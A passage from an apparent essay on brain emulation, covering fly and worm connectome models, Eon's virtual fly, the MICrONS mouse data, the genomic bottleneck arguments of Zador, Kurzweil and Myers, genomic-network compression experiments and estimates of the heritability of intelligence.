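Shiu and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 91% for the model, over 164 predictions. Press reports, such as Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*, often give 95% instead, as does an announcement by a co-founder of Eon Systems, the start-up where Shiu now works. The paper does contain a figure of 95%, but that is how often a version of the model with stronger synapses agreed with the standard version.

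The press figure may instead come from the experiment on 106 cell types, since 101 of 106 is 95%. That percentage overstates how good the model was, because only 14 of the cell types made flies extend the proboscis. A rule that always predicted no movement would have been right 92 times, or 87%. The model identified ten of the 14, with one false positive. Its accuracy on the predictions outside this experiment was 84%.

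The model's most impressive successes were predictions that contradicted what researchers might have expected. Taste neurons called Ir94e were thought to attract flies to mild salt. In the model they suppressed feeding, though too weakly to stop the response to strong sugar, and experiments in live flies confirmed both predictions. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to the same cell in the grooming circuit, through 103 and 78 synapses, so both would be expected to activate it. In the model only the first group did, and recordings from flies showed the same result. Three inhibitory neurons blocked the second group's signal in the model, but Shiu and colleagues had not yet tested that explanation in flies.

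The model also gets some cell types wrong. A type called Phantom triggers feeding in real flies, probably by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. The model cannot reproduce this because that second neuron is already silent in the model, so inhibiting it has no effect. Another type, Usnea, is necessary for feeding in flies but not in the model. When the team disabled a gene that neurons need to process neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced, which suggests that Usnea works partly through neuropeptides, which the model leaves out.

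Some errors in the settings matter much more than others. When the team changed the strength of every synapse by 30%, overall accuracy was still between 85% and 88%. But when they treated glutamate as excitatory instead of inhibitory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and the false positive rate in the experiment on 106 cell types rose from 1% to 16%. So the wiring was useful only with a fairly accurate guess about which neurons inhibit others.

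These results are consistent with the poor fit in the worm, because the two teams tested their models in different ways. Shiu and colleagues mostly tested yes-or-no outcomes along strong pathways from sense organs to muscles, and they warn that the model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate. Randi and colleagues compared the sizes of responses across thousands of pairs of neurons. The fly model would probably do much worse on that kind of test.

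### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems released a video in which a virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, walks on and eats. The announcement, quoted in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, claimed this was the first whole-brain emulation to close the loop from perception to action. Eon's engineers described the work more modestly in their technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), as an integration of existing brain and body models.

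The program repeats a cycle every 15 milliseconds. Contact with virtual sugar or dust activates the matching sensory neurons in Shiu's model, and the activity spreads through the connectome. The program then reads a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain towards the body, and passes the result to separate software that moves the legs. The movement changes what the fly senses in the next cycle.

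| Part of the virtual fly | Origin |
|---|---|
| Connections between brain neurons | Measured, from the FlyWire connectome |
| Signs of the connections | Predicted by software from images |
| Behaviour of each neuron | Identical model neurons from Shiu and colleagues |
| Vision | A separate model with little effect on behaviour so far |
| Link from brain to body | A few descending neurons, with the strength of their effects chosen by hand |
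| Leg movements when walking | Software trained to imitate real flies |
| Body | A published model based on an X-ray scan of a fly |

The measured wiring thus helps determine when the fly turns, grooms or eats, but not how its legs move, which is much of what makes the video look lifelike. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes another virtual fly that walks and flies without a connectome, controlled by an artificial network trained to mimic real flies.

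Bingni Brunton's group at the University of Washington made the same point more starkly in *The digital sphinx*, which appeared a few weeks after the video. They connected a worm's wiring to a fly's body, routing signals from the body to the worm's sensory neurons at random and training a network to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's legs. The hybrid walked realistically, even though worms have no legs. Realistic movement is therefore weak evidence that a connectome is working as it does in the animal. Eon's design is more meaningful because it uses neurons that experiments have linked to turning, walking and grooming. But its engineers used only a handful of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons, and they acknowledge that the result does not prove that structure alone can produce a fly's full range of behaviour.

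Some supporters of brain emulation objected to the word "upload". The Carboncopies foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* called for agreed definitions and tests. Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon, said he had urged the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*. The Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант found no peer-reviewed paper on the combined system as of October 2026. In March, Eon was planning to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Just mapping a mouse brain will take another 10 to 15 years, according to estimates cited by MIT's McGovern Institute.

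### A longer map and a fly that cannot play Doom

Neuroscientists also asked how Eon's model could control a body when it seemed to lack a spinal cord, according to *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*. The brain connectome that Eon used does not include the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. In September 2026 the Janelia Research Campus, Google and their collaborators published a map of a male fly that includes the cord. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date. It has more than 166,000 neurons and about 125 million synaptic connections. The team sorted the neurons into 11,691 types and compared them with an earlier female map, according to Infobae's *Google creó el mapa del cerebro de una mosca* (2026). They found 262 types that only one sex has and 114 that both sexes have but with different wiring.

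Within days, programmers had connected the map to video games. Leong (2026), in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*, described versions for Doom, Super Mario 64, Beat Saber and Minecraft, and concluded that such projects were confirming that the map was useful. Alex Wormuth's Doom project is the most interesting, because it includes a form of learning. It converts each frame into input for 3,335 brightness-sensitive and 811 colour-sensitive neurons, then turns the resulting activity into commands to turn, move or shoot.

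When the character is hurt, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons. According to *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM*, a report on the gaming site PlayGround.ru, this changes the strength of almost 4,200 connections in the mushroom body, a region where flies form memories. Wormuth warned that he had no evidence yet that the model learns to survive longer, and an earlier version had failed tests of simple conditioning. The character was still dying after thousands of rounds when Infobae covered the project.

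The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined the code behind these demonstrations where he could find it, and concluded in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that most of them do not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of the Beat Saber version had trained it heavily on one song, so it made little use of what it saw and could not play other songs. Some programmers had put a flexible trained network on top of the connectome, and others had used backpropagation to change the connectome's own settings. In such cases the training could explain the performance, as it did in the digital sphinx. Mineault still considers a working loop through an intact connectome a research problem, although the new map makes it easier to attempt because it includes the nerve cord through which the brain controls the body.

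### Fitting what the map leaves out

Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same properties because nobody had measured the real ones. Researchers can instead estimate those properties, using the connectome to limit the possible values. To do this, they need to fit the model to either a task that the circuit performs or recordings of its activity.

Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) modelled 64 types of neuron in the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. They used the connectome to set which neurons connected and through how many synapses. Neurons of the same type shared the same properties, which left 734 numbers to find, far fewer than if each of the tens of thousands of neurons had its own settings. The team found these numbers by training the network to detect motion in videos, without using any recordings from flies. The activity of its neurons still matched results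 from about 25 independent studies, as Троицкий вариант reports. Sebastian Seung, one of the leaders of FlyWire, told The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* that studies like this mark the start of a new field of connectome-based simulation.

The method depends on knowing what a circuit is for. Motion detection is a plausible guess for this part of the fly's brain, and the eye repeats nearly the same small circuit hundreds of times, so a model can use the same few parameters for every copy. Most regions of human cortex have no such obvious task. If Marblestone and colleagues are right that the brain has many objectives that vary by region and age, researchers would have to identify each objective before they could use it to fit a model.

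Recordings are the alternative. In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025), Beiran and Litwin-Kumar analysed how many a modeller would need. They created an artificial "teacher" network to stand in for a brain. They gave a second network, the "student", the teacher's exact connections but not the properties of its neurons, such as how strongly each one responds to input. They trained the student to reproduce what the teacher did.

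A student network given only the teacher's connectome often failed to recover the teacher's internal activity. It could match the teacher's output while most of its neurons behaved differently, because many combinations of neuron properties gave the same output. When Beiran and Litwin-Kumar also trained the student on the activity of a small subset of the teacher's neurons, the activity of the unrecorded neurons began to match too. The number of recordings needed depended mainly on how many independent patterns the network's activity contained, and much less on its size. A network of a million neurons that rise and fall in a few common patterns might therefore need recordings from relatively few of them.

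This is encouraging for emulation, because nobody can record every neuron in a large brain. But the student had a perfect copy of the teacher's connections, and the teacher had no signalling outside them. A real connectome contains errors and omits neuropeptides. Randi and colleagues had far more extensive measurements of the worm, but fitting the known connections to them still gave poor agreement. Recordings can determine the values of the parts in a model, but they cannot make up for a missing part. It is also unknown how many independent patterns a human brain's activity contains, and the number could be large.

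### Recording a mouse before cutting its brain

The MICrONS consortium, which published its main results in 2025, made the largest comparison of wiring and activity in a mammal. Its researchers showed videos to a mouse and recorded calcium signals from about 75,000 neurons in its visual cortex. They then removed the same cubic millimetre of tissue, imaged it with electron microscopes, and matched the recorded neurons to their reconstructed shapes. The tissue contains more than 200,000 cells and about 523 million synapses.

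Wang and colleagues, in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025), trained an artificial neural network on this kind of recording. The network learned to predict each neuron's response from the video and from measurements of the mouse's behaviour, such as its running and pupil size. After training on several mice, it could adapt to a new mouse from a relatively short recording. It also predicted responses to kinds of image absent from its training data, including artificial patterns of moving dots.

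The result is a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, because the network's connections came from training and do not correspond to those in the mouse's cortex. Press coverage called it a digital twin.

Ding and colleagues (2025), part of the consortium, used the model's description of what each neuron responds to to test whether neurons with similar responses were more likely to have synapses with each other. They were, even after allowing for how close together their branches ran. Wiring and activity are related in mammalian cortex, but this is a statistical tendency and does not specify how a given neuron will respond.

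None of these MICrONS studies reproduced the recorded activity by simulating the reconstructed wiring. Doing so is difficult because many of the axons in a cubic millimetre of cortex come from cells outside it, so a model would lack much of its input. Proofreaders had also corrected the complete axons of only a small fraction of the neurons when the results appeared.

### Reflexes and learned skills

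Synaptic strength has caused the least trouble so far of the quantities that a connectome leaves out. Synapse counts were a good enough substitute for predicting the fly's reflexes, and Holler and colleagues' work on mouse cortex suggests that measuring each synapse's size could improve on them. Neuromodulators and other chemical signals are harder to handle because they can change how a circuit works without altering its wiring. They account for some of the clearest failures in both the worm and the fly. Randi and colleagues suggest that fast signalling by diffusion may particularly suit the worm's tiny body, so it might matter less in a larger brain. But mammalian cortex also contains neuropeptides and their receptors, and a model would still need to include slower chemical effects on mood, arousal and attention.

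Plasticity, the ability of connections to change, has been tested the least. The fly model has fixed connections and runs for a second at a time, and Eon's engineers list learning among the things their virtual fly largely lacks. The Doom project tried adding a learning rule to the brain region where flies form memories, but the rule has not worked so far.

The successes in flies may also owe a lot to the choice of behaviours, since feeding and grooming are reflexes that flies perform without training. According to Mineault, wiring drives function in the fly's highly stereotyped brain, whereas learning accounts for much of the function of mammalian cortex. A reflex circuit can tolerate approximate synaptic strengths, as the 30% changes showed. But a learned skill may depend on small differences among many synapses, and replacing each strength with a synapse count could then erase part of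 what the animal had learned.

Stereotyped wiring also made the fly model easier to check. Shiu and colleagues built it from one dead female and were able to test it on other flies because researchers can find the same cell types in every individual. A neuron in a person's cortex has no exact counterpart in anyone else's, so to check an emulation of its learned responses, researchers would need recordings from the same person before the scan, as MICrONS obtained for one cubic millimetre of a mouse's cortex.

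## How much of a brain can the genome specify?

The human genome holds less than one gigabyte of information, far too little to list the brain's connections. Neuroscientists call this limit the genomic bottleneck, because everything a child inherits about brain wiring through DNA has to fit within it. Some people infer from this limit that brains must learn nearly everything, while others infer that the brain's design must be simple enough to write down.

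### Counting the bits

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, gave the best-known version of the calculation. He assumed 10¹¹ neurons with about 10³ synapses each, or 10¹⁴ synapses in all. Picking out one target from 10¹¹ neurons takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits, so the full list needs

10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.

The genome holds at most 6.2 × 10⁹ bits, so a full list of the brain's connections would be about 600,000 times too long to fit in it. Zador says the gap is "at least six orders of magnitude", or a factor of a million, which is slightly more than his own numbers give.

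His 37 bits per synapse is also generous, because neurons connect mostly to cells nearby and the order of the list does not matter. Suppose instead that each neuron chooses its 10³ targets from the 10⁵ nearest cells. The number of possible choices is the binomial coefficient C(10⁵, 10³), and

log₂ C(10⁵, 10³) ≈ 8,100 bits per neuron,

or about 8 bits per synapse. The total falls to 8 × 10¹⁴ bits, which is still 130,000 times the size of the genome. *Lost in translation*, a paper on how far brains differ between people, uses a lower figure of one bit per synapse and calls even that a conservative estimate of the brain's complexity.

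Much of the genome may also do nothing. Comparisons between mammals suggest that natural selection preserves only about 8% of human DNA, although estimates vary. That leaves about 5 × 10⁸ bits, or roughly 60 megabytes, to specify the whole body.

| What the list records | Bits needed | Multiple of the whole genome | Multiple of the preserved 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each target, out of all neurons | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | 600,000 | 7 million |
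| Each neuron's targets, out of 10⁵ nearby cells | 8 × 10¹⁴ | 130,000 | 1.6 million |
| One bit per synapse | 10¹⁴ | 16,000 | 200,000 |

The same problem arises in mice. *Constructive connectomics*, a paper on how axons find their way, estimates that a naive list of a mouse's brain connections would take about 10 terabytes, more than 10,000 times the capacity of its genome.

### Worms and lungfish

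The genome of the worm *C. elegans* has more than enough room to list the connections between its neurons. A table with one entry for every possible pair of the worm's 302 neurons has about 90,000 entries, and the genome can hold about 2 × 10⁸ bits. Zador concludes that a genome like this can encode a lookup table of connections, which would fit with how little the wiring varies between worms. The worm's DNA may not work this way, though, since growth rules could produce equally consistent wiring. The human genome is about 30 times as large as the worm's, but the human brain has nearly 300 million times as many neurons.

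The marbled lungfish has more than 40 times as much DNA as a human, so Zador suggests that the human genome could have grown larger if that had been useful. But the amount of DNA is a poor measure of the information in it, because large genomes are very repetitive. Even if every base carried information, a genome the size of the lungfish's would still be about 15,000 times too small to hold Zador's list.

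Mutation may set the tighter limit. Every generation introduces copying errors, and natural selection can remove the harmful ones only when some individuals leave fewer offspring than others. The more useful DNA a species has, the more errors selection must remove, but it doesn't need to remove errors in DNA that has no function. A lungfish can therefore have a very large genome without inheriting more useful information than a human does.

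### Where the rest of the detail comes from

If the wiring holds 130,000 times as much information as the genome, then the genome has room to list less than 0.001% of it. This doesn't show that experience supplies the other 99.999%, because a list of connections can be much longer than necessary. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" takes one line and specifies a grid of any size.

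The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. For the wiring of a brain, very roughly,

K(wiring) ≤ genome + egg and physics + chance + experience,

with each term measured in bits. Zador's calculation shows that the genome cannot specify an arbitrary wiring diagram of that size by itself. It does not show how complex the actual wiring is, or how to divide the remainder among the other terms.

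Some neuroscientists have used the same gap to argue that brains are simpler than they look. *Comments and General Discussion on “The Anatomical Problem Posed by Brain Complexity”* says that nothing can be more complex than the program and data that define it. It concludes that a brain built from a gigabyte of genetic information must be far less complex than connectome projects imply, and that the datasets they plan are "likely to be hugely redundant". This follows only if chance and experience add little to the brain's complexity. That may be a fair guess for the general plan of the cortex, but it does not apply to memories, which a person acquires after the genome is fixed.

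Growth can produce a lot of detail from few instructions. As cells divide in an embryo, closely related cells tend to stay near each other and use similar genes. *Constructive connectomics* proposes that the resulting gradients of gene activity guide growing axons like a road network. *Developmental Self-Construction and -Configuration of Functional Neocortical Neuronal Networks* tested a related idea in a simulation, where a gene network in one precursor cell directed the growth of a three-dimensional field of neurons. These neurons could then restore and classify patterns in their input.

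The brain's own activity can add more structure. In the developing retina, waves of spontaneous firing begin before the eyes have seen anything, and cells that fire together can strengthen their shared connections. *Neural networks grown and self-organized by noise* describes an algorithm modelled on the early visual system. The algorithm grows a layered network from a single cell and organises the connections between layers so that neighbouring inputs feed neighbouring units, without a list of connections or any training images.

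Chance may account for most of the bits. In the model proposed by *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (2024), the genome stores probabilities instead of connections. The strength of the synapse from neuron i to neuron j is a random draw,

wᵢⱼ ~ P(w | θ_ab),

where a and b are the two neurons' cell types and θ_ab is a small set of inherited numbers for that pair of types. With 3,000 cell types, to take a round number, there would be 9 million ordered pairs. Two eight-bit numbers for each pair would come to about 1.4 × 10⁸ bits, which fits comfortably into even the preserved 8% of the genome. Development would then draw a different connectome for every individual.

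If most such draws produce a working brain, a builder of brain-like AI needs only the probabilities, not any particular draw. *Lost in translation* concludes that much of the brain's architecture cannot be the same in everyone, because the genome is too small to specify it. That is probably true of individual connections, but the argument holds only if the wiring is hard to compress. Even a small genome could specify a simple rule, such as the grid, that would produce the same large structure in every brain.

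Genes can also use information already in the environment, much as a programmer calls a library function instead of writing it. Suppose evolution favoured children who knew what a bear looks like. The genome would not have to describe a bear if parents reliably pointed bears out and children were inclined to pay attention. The relevant quantity is then K(brain | environment), the length of the shortest program that produces the brain given the environment as input. This may be far smaller than K(brain).

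This means a small genome could achieve more, but only with information that the environment reliably supplies. It also makes inheriting something harder to distinguish from learning it. If "innate" means developing reliably without relevant experience, the child in this example learns the idea of a bear and inherits only the inclination to learn it.

Bits are a poor measure of inherited ability. A short rule might set up a circuit that an animal depends on from birth, and two people might behave much the same despite differing in billions of connections. Zador did the calculation in a paper arguing that most animal behaviour is innate.

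### Kurzweil's million lines of code

Ray Kurzweil used the size of the genome to argue that the brain's design must be compact. The biologist PZ Myers quotes a press account of Kurzweil's reasoning in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*. In that account, the genome holds about 800 million bytes, which compress to about 50 million because much of it is repetitive. Kurzweil assigned half of that to the brain and equated the resulting 25 million bytes with a million lines of code. His 50 million bytes is close to the 60 megabytes that selection appears to preserve, although he calculated it differently.

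Myers replied that "the genome is not the program; it's the data". In his view, the program is the organism's development, in which cells use the genome as they respond to one another and to their surroundings. One of his examples is RHEB, a protein active in the brain that is 184 amino acids long and that Kurzweil's scheme would reduce to about 12 bytes of code. But RHEB helps control cell growth through its effects on other proteins, and biologists had to discover those effects by experiment. Deriving a brain from DNA would require simulating all such interactions throughout development.

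Myers added that scientists could not yet predict from a protein's sequence how it folds. DeepMind's AlphaFold can now do this well for most single proteins. But scientists cannot tell everything a protein does in a cell from its shape alone, so most of the difficulty he described remains.

Kurzweil answered that he had cited the genome's size to rebut claims that a brain would take trillions of lines of code, and had never proposed decoding the genome to reverse-engineer the brain. He also pointed to the brain's repetition, saying that the cerebellum contains about ten billion copies of a module of four neuron types and the cortex about a billion copies of a more complicated one. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, objected that the size of a seed does not limit the complexity of a process that keeps adding information. Counting the transistors in a processor,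 he wrote, does not reveal how much information is in the operating systems and games that run on it. He added that although the cortex's pyramidal neurons share a general form, each differs in important ways that the genome does not specify.

Myers is right about the adult brain. Kurzweil's figure can limit only what a person inherits through DNA, and it assumes a living cell that can use the DNA. But Myers does not show that most of the information added during growth is design. Much of it could be incidental variation that a working brain tolerates. Kurzweil's estimate may therefore be roughly right for the inherited recipe that a builder of brain-like AI would want, though it is wrong as a measure of what an emulator would have to copy.

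A short program can still be very hard to find. Twenty-five million bytes is 200 million bits, so there are 2²⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible programs of that length. Kurzweil expected to narrow the search by studying finished brains, so his argument from the genome leaves most of the search to neuroscience.

### Growth without a shortcut

In *The Self-Assembling Brain*, the neurobiologist Peter Robin Hiesinger argues that a small genome can be so hard to interpret because the information in a neural network has to unfold through a process that takes time and energy. TechTalks' *What AI researchers can learn from the self-assembling brain* (2021) explains that the genes active at one step make products that change which genes are active at the next. The only way to work out the finished brain from the starting state is therefore to run every step.

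Very small computer programs can behave like this. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. One such machine has five states, two symbols and a table that fits into about 50 bits. When started on a blank tape, it runs for 47,176,870 steps before it stops. The table is short enough to memorise, but reading it gives little idea of what the machine will do.

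Hiesinger also doubts that anyone can create something close to human-like intelligence without such a growth process, according to the notes to *BI 124 Peter Robin Hiesinger*, an interview on the podcast Brain Inspired. This does not follow from the difficulty of predicting growth. An engineer can copy a finished network without repeating the process that made it, and a brain scan would capture the result of development without the growth. Hiesinger's argument is a serious objection to deriving a brain from its DNA, but not to copying one, and engineers might arrive at an equivalent architecture by other means.

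### The genome as a generative model

Biologists have long disagreed about what kind of description a genome is. Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, reject the popular idea of a blueprint because no part of the genome corresponds to a particular part of the body, as a line on an architect's plan corresponds to a wall. A blueprint also gives no building instructions and leaves no room for differences between genetically identical animals raised in the same conditions. They think "program" is a better term, but it suggests an explicit series of instructions, which nobody has found in DNA. A recipe comes closer, since a cook relies on chemistry that isn't written in the recipe and no two cakes come out the same, but they find this comparison too vague to build a theory on.

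They propose that the genome encodes a generative model, by analogy with a type of neural network called a variational autoencoder. The network's encoder compresses an image, of a horse for example, into a short set of numbers called latent variables, and its decoder expands those numbers into an image. The narrow middle layer prevents the network from memorising every picture, so it has to store what horses have in common. It can then generate new horses by sampling slightly different numbers.

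In the analogy, evolution is the encoder, the DNA sequence holds the latent variables, and the developing embryo is the decoder. Each gene affects many traits and each trait depends on many genes, so no stretch of DNA has to correspond to any one feature. By selecting combinations of genes, breeders can still change one trait with little effect on the average values of others. Mitchell and Cheney point out that some image generators are similar, in that they describe a face with thousands of shared numbers, yet a user can change the face's age without changing the rest.

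The comparison with an autoencoder is inexact. An autoencoder's decoder exists before it receives any latent variables, whereas an embryo starts with the proteins in the egg and builds the rest of its decoder as it grows. An autoencoder varies its output by sampling the latent variables, but in an embryo the variation comes from the random motion of molecules during development. The genome also steers how proteins fold, cells stick together and membranes stretch, without encoding the physics of these processes. Mitchell and Cheney list as an open question how much this physics contributes to development.

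Their proposal is a framework, and experiments have yet to show that it predicts development better than the alternatives. If it is broadly right, sequencing more genomes will not uncover a passage that describes how the cortex learns. Researchers would have to work out the learning principles by studying developing and adult brains, and use genetics to test which molecules matter.

### Squeezing a network through a small genome

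Zador thinks the bottleneck may improve brains as well as limit them. A learner with too many adjustable numbers can fit its examples perfectly and still predict new cases wrongly. Given the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10, but a polynomial with five free coefficients can pass through all four points and then predict 42. Machine-learning researchers call this overfitting, and a constraint that discourages it a regulariser. A small genome might act as a regulariser because it has room for rules that work widely but not for details that helped only a few ancestors.

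Zador and his colleagues tested the idea on artificial networks. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, used a small "genomic" network, G, to generate the connections of a larger network that performs a task. Every neuron in the large network has a binary label. The small network receives the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them, and by repeating this for every pair it fills in the entire large network. The aim is to minimise

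J = E₀(G) + γH(G),

where E₀ is the large network's error before it has had any training of its own, H is the complexity of the small network, and γ sets the balance between them. In practice, the team fixed the size of the small network and reduced the error as far as they could.

The researchers alternated between training the large network and training the small one. In the version for handwritten digits, they briefly trained the large network on 10,000 images, then trained the small network to reproduce the resulting connection strengths. The small network then generated a new large network to start the next round. After 500 rounds, they tested how accurately the generated network could identify digits in images not used in training, without training it further. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

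| Task | Compression | Performance before any further training |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94%, against 98% for an ordinary trained network |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79%, against 98% |
| Small photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76%, against 89% |
| BeamRider, a video game | Up to about 3,500-fold | Close to the trained level |
| HalfCheetah, a simulated runner | 4.9-fold | Close to the trained level |

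Shuvaev and colleagues used 1,973 numbers to generate 636,010, a 322-fold compression. When they shuffled the generated connections, accuracy fell to chance, so accuracy depended on the pattern of connections as well as their typical strengths.

The evidence that compression produces more general rules is mixed. A network built from a genome that encoded digit-reading learned to recognise clothing somewhat more slowly than one that started from random connections. Shuvaev and colleagues suspect that both tasks were too simple to require general features of images. A genome trained on photographs helped a network learn to recognise pictures of house numbers as much as copying every connection from the photograph network did, with 92 times fewer values. When the team transferred only the first layer, which responds to simple visual features, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy after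 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 for a direct copy. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random connections.

The clearest sign of regularisation came from HalfCheetah. Ordinary training often produced runners that earned high scores by sliding on their backs or tumbling forward on their heads. Runners generated from a compressed genome used a normal gait. When the team raised gravity by 50%, both kinds of runner did badly at first, but the compressed ones adapted much faster because they did not have to unlearn sliding or tumbling.

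These compression ratios are well below what a brain would need. Diamond's press release on the experiments, *DNA to AI*, gives a figure of 400,000-fold for the brain, more than 100 times the best result in the games. Shuvaev and colleagues argue that their method should scale well, because the length of each label grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. Labeling each of 86 billion neurons would take 37 bits, so the small network would need 74 inputs for a pair. But 37 bits is the minimum needed to tell the neurons apart, and nobody knows how large a genomic network would have to be to generate a useful brain of that size.

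The method is also given information that the genome does not store. This includes the neurons' labels, and in the digit task the input neurons' labels encode where each pixel lies in the image. An embryo has to provide every cell with that kind of positional information as it grows. The engineers also chose the number of layers in advance, and the compression ratios do not count that choice. Finally, the small network learns directly from the large network's trained connections, whereas animals cannot write what they have learned into their genes. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge this and do not present their procedure as a realistic model of evolution.

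### A better start or faster learning

The compressed networks started out better but did not learn faster. In the photograph task, their learning curve matched that of an ordinary network that had already had some training. A newborn with this kind of inheritance would have useful abilities at birth but would need as much practice to improve as any other learner at the same level.

Other experiments suggest that inherited structure can do more. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Vazquez (2026) report that simulated evolution gave networks built-in tendencies that sped up later learning. The journal eLife called the evidence incomplete and questioned how much the models differ from earlier ones. *Complex computation from developmental priors* approaches the bottleneck differently, by evolving the rules for wiring a network instead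 of its individual connection strengths.

Shuvaev and colleagues passed only the initial connections through their bottleneck and left the learning rule fixed. They suggest evolving the two together in future work. A real genome also encodes the molecules that change synapses, and this inherited information may matter most for building a machine that learns as people do.

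## How much of human intelligence is acquired after birth?

The genome is far too small to list a brain's connections, but we can't tell from its size alone how much of a person's intelligence comes from experience. People who argue about nature and nurture are often asking different questions. Some ask which abilities a child would develop without the relevant experience. Others ask why one person scores higher on a test than another. Someone designing a machine mostly needs to know how much of the information in an adult brain came from the genome and how much came through the senses. Good evidence on one question can be almost useless for the others.

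### Heritable but entirely learned

Heritability is a measure of why people differ. It is the share of the variation in a trait, within a particular population, that goes with genetic variation:

h² = Var(G) / Var(P).

Here Var(P) is the variance of the trait and Var(G) is the part of that variance that genetic differences account for.

Imagine an island where half the children have red hair, for genetic reasons, and the only school admits nobody else. The school teaches Latin. Its pupils learn 2,000 words on average, with a standard deviation of 300 that has nothing to do with their genes, and the other children learn none. The gap between the two groups contributes 1,000², or 1,000,000, to the variance in vocabulary. The differences among the pupils contribute half of 300², or 45,000. So

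h² = 1,000,000 / 1,045,000 ≈ 0.96.

Latin vocabulary on the island is 96% heritable, even though everyone who knows any Latin learned it at school. If the school admitted all children, heritability would fall to nearly zero, although pupils would still learn in the same way. Conversely, the number of fingers a person has isn't learned, but its heritability is low because most people with fewer than ten lost some in accidents.

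*Missing Heritability*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a more realistic example. Suppose a gene makes parents read to their children more, and the reading raises the children's IQ. The children tend to inherit the gene, so it will look like a gene for IQ, but editing it in a child would not change that child's IQ. Another gene could make a child ask for more books, and so act through the child's own behaviour, but still by way of learning. *The distance between genotype and human intelligence is long* argues that experience comes between genes and intelligence at many points like this. Thousands of genetic variants are associated with intelligence, and each typically accounts for only 0.01 to 0.02% of the variation.

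### What twins, siblings and genomes show

Identical twins share essentially all their DNA, and fraternal twins share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. If growing up in the same family makes both kinds of twins more alike by the same amount, c², their correlations on a test should be

r_identical = h² + c²,  r_fraternal = h²/2 + c²,

which gives h² = 2(r_identical − r_fraternal). Correlations of 0.8 and 0.5, for example, would mean a heritability of 0.6. The method overestimates heritability if identical twins have more similar environments than fraternal twins do. It underestimates heritability if people tend to marry others with similar genes for the trait, because fraternal twins then share more than half of the relevant variation.

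Researchers can also estimate heritability from DNA. Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, used the whole genomes of 347,630 people in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. They tested whether unrelated people who shared slightly more DNA also had slightly more similar traits, including scores on a brief reasoning test. In Britain, people's DNA and many of their circumstances both vary by region, which inflated the first estimates for the test and for years of education. According to the geneticist Sasha Gusev, in *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, the two estimates were 48 to 61% at first and 32 to 34% after the team allowed for ancestry and geography. Nobody knows whether this correction was too large or too small.

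Comparing siblings avoids most of this problem, because chance determines which of a parent's genes each child receives. *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects* found that the heritability due to common genetic variants was much lower when estimated from differences between siblings than from the whole population. Similarly, in *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development*, Malawsky, Koko and colleagues (2026) found that in British families a child's polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many variants, was less strongly associated with IQ once they had allowed for the parents' scores.

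The table compares estimates for cognitive ability. The estimate in the last row relies on some siblings sharing slightly more than half of their variable DNA and others slightly less. It comes from Astral Codex Ten's *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won*, which warns that the estimate is very uncertain.

| Method | Heritability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Twins, in infancy | About 0.2 | Malawsky and colleagues |
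| Twins, in adulthood | About 0.6 | Malawsky and colleagues |
| DNA of British children aged 4 to 16 | 0.46 to 0.56 | Malawsky and colleagues |
| Relatives in the UK Biobank | 0.41 | Wainschtein and colleagues |
| Whole genomes of unrelated people | 0.33 | Wainschtein and colleagues |
| Common variants, whole population | 0.24 | *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses* |
| Common variants, between siblings | 0.14 | *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses* |
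| Chance differences in how much DNA siblings share | 0.75 | *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won* |

Some of the disagreement comes from noise in the tests. The UK Biobank's reasoning test has a reliability of about 0.61, so roughly two-fifths of the variation in scores is noise. Correcting for that would raise the whole-genome estimate from 0.33 to about 0.55, close to the twin figure. Gusev thinks twin studies overestimate heritability by a factor of about two, because three newer methods give an average of around 0.3 across many traits, while twin studies give 0.5 to 0.6. But the largest sibling study behind that average left out cognitive traits. *Nature, nurture, and socioeconomic outcomes* (Markel, Beauchamp and colleagues, 2025) included them and, in about 80,000 pairs of siblings, found sizeable genetic influences on cognitive performance, but robust evidence of family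 influence on how far people went in school.

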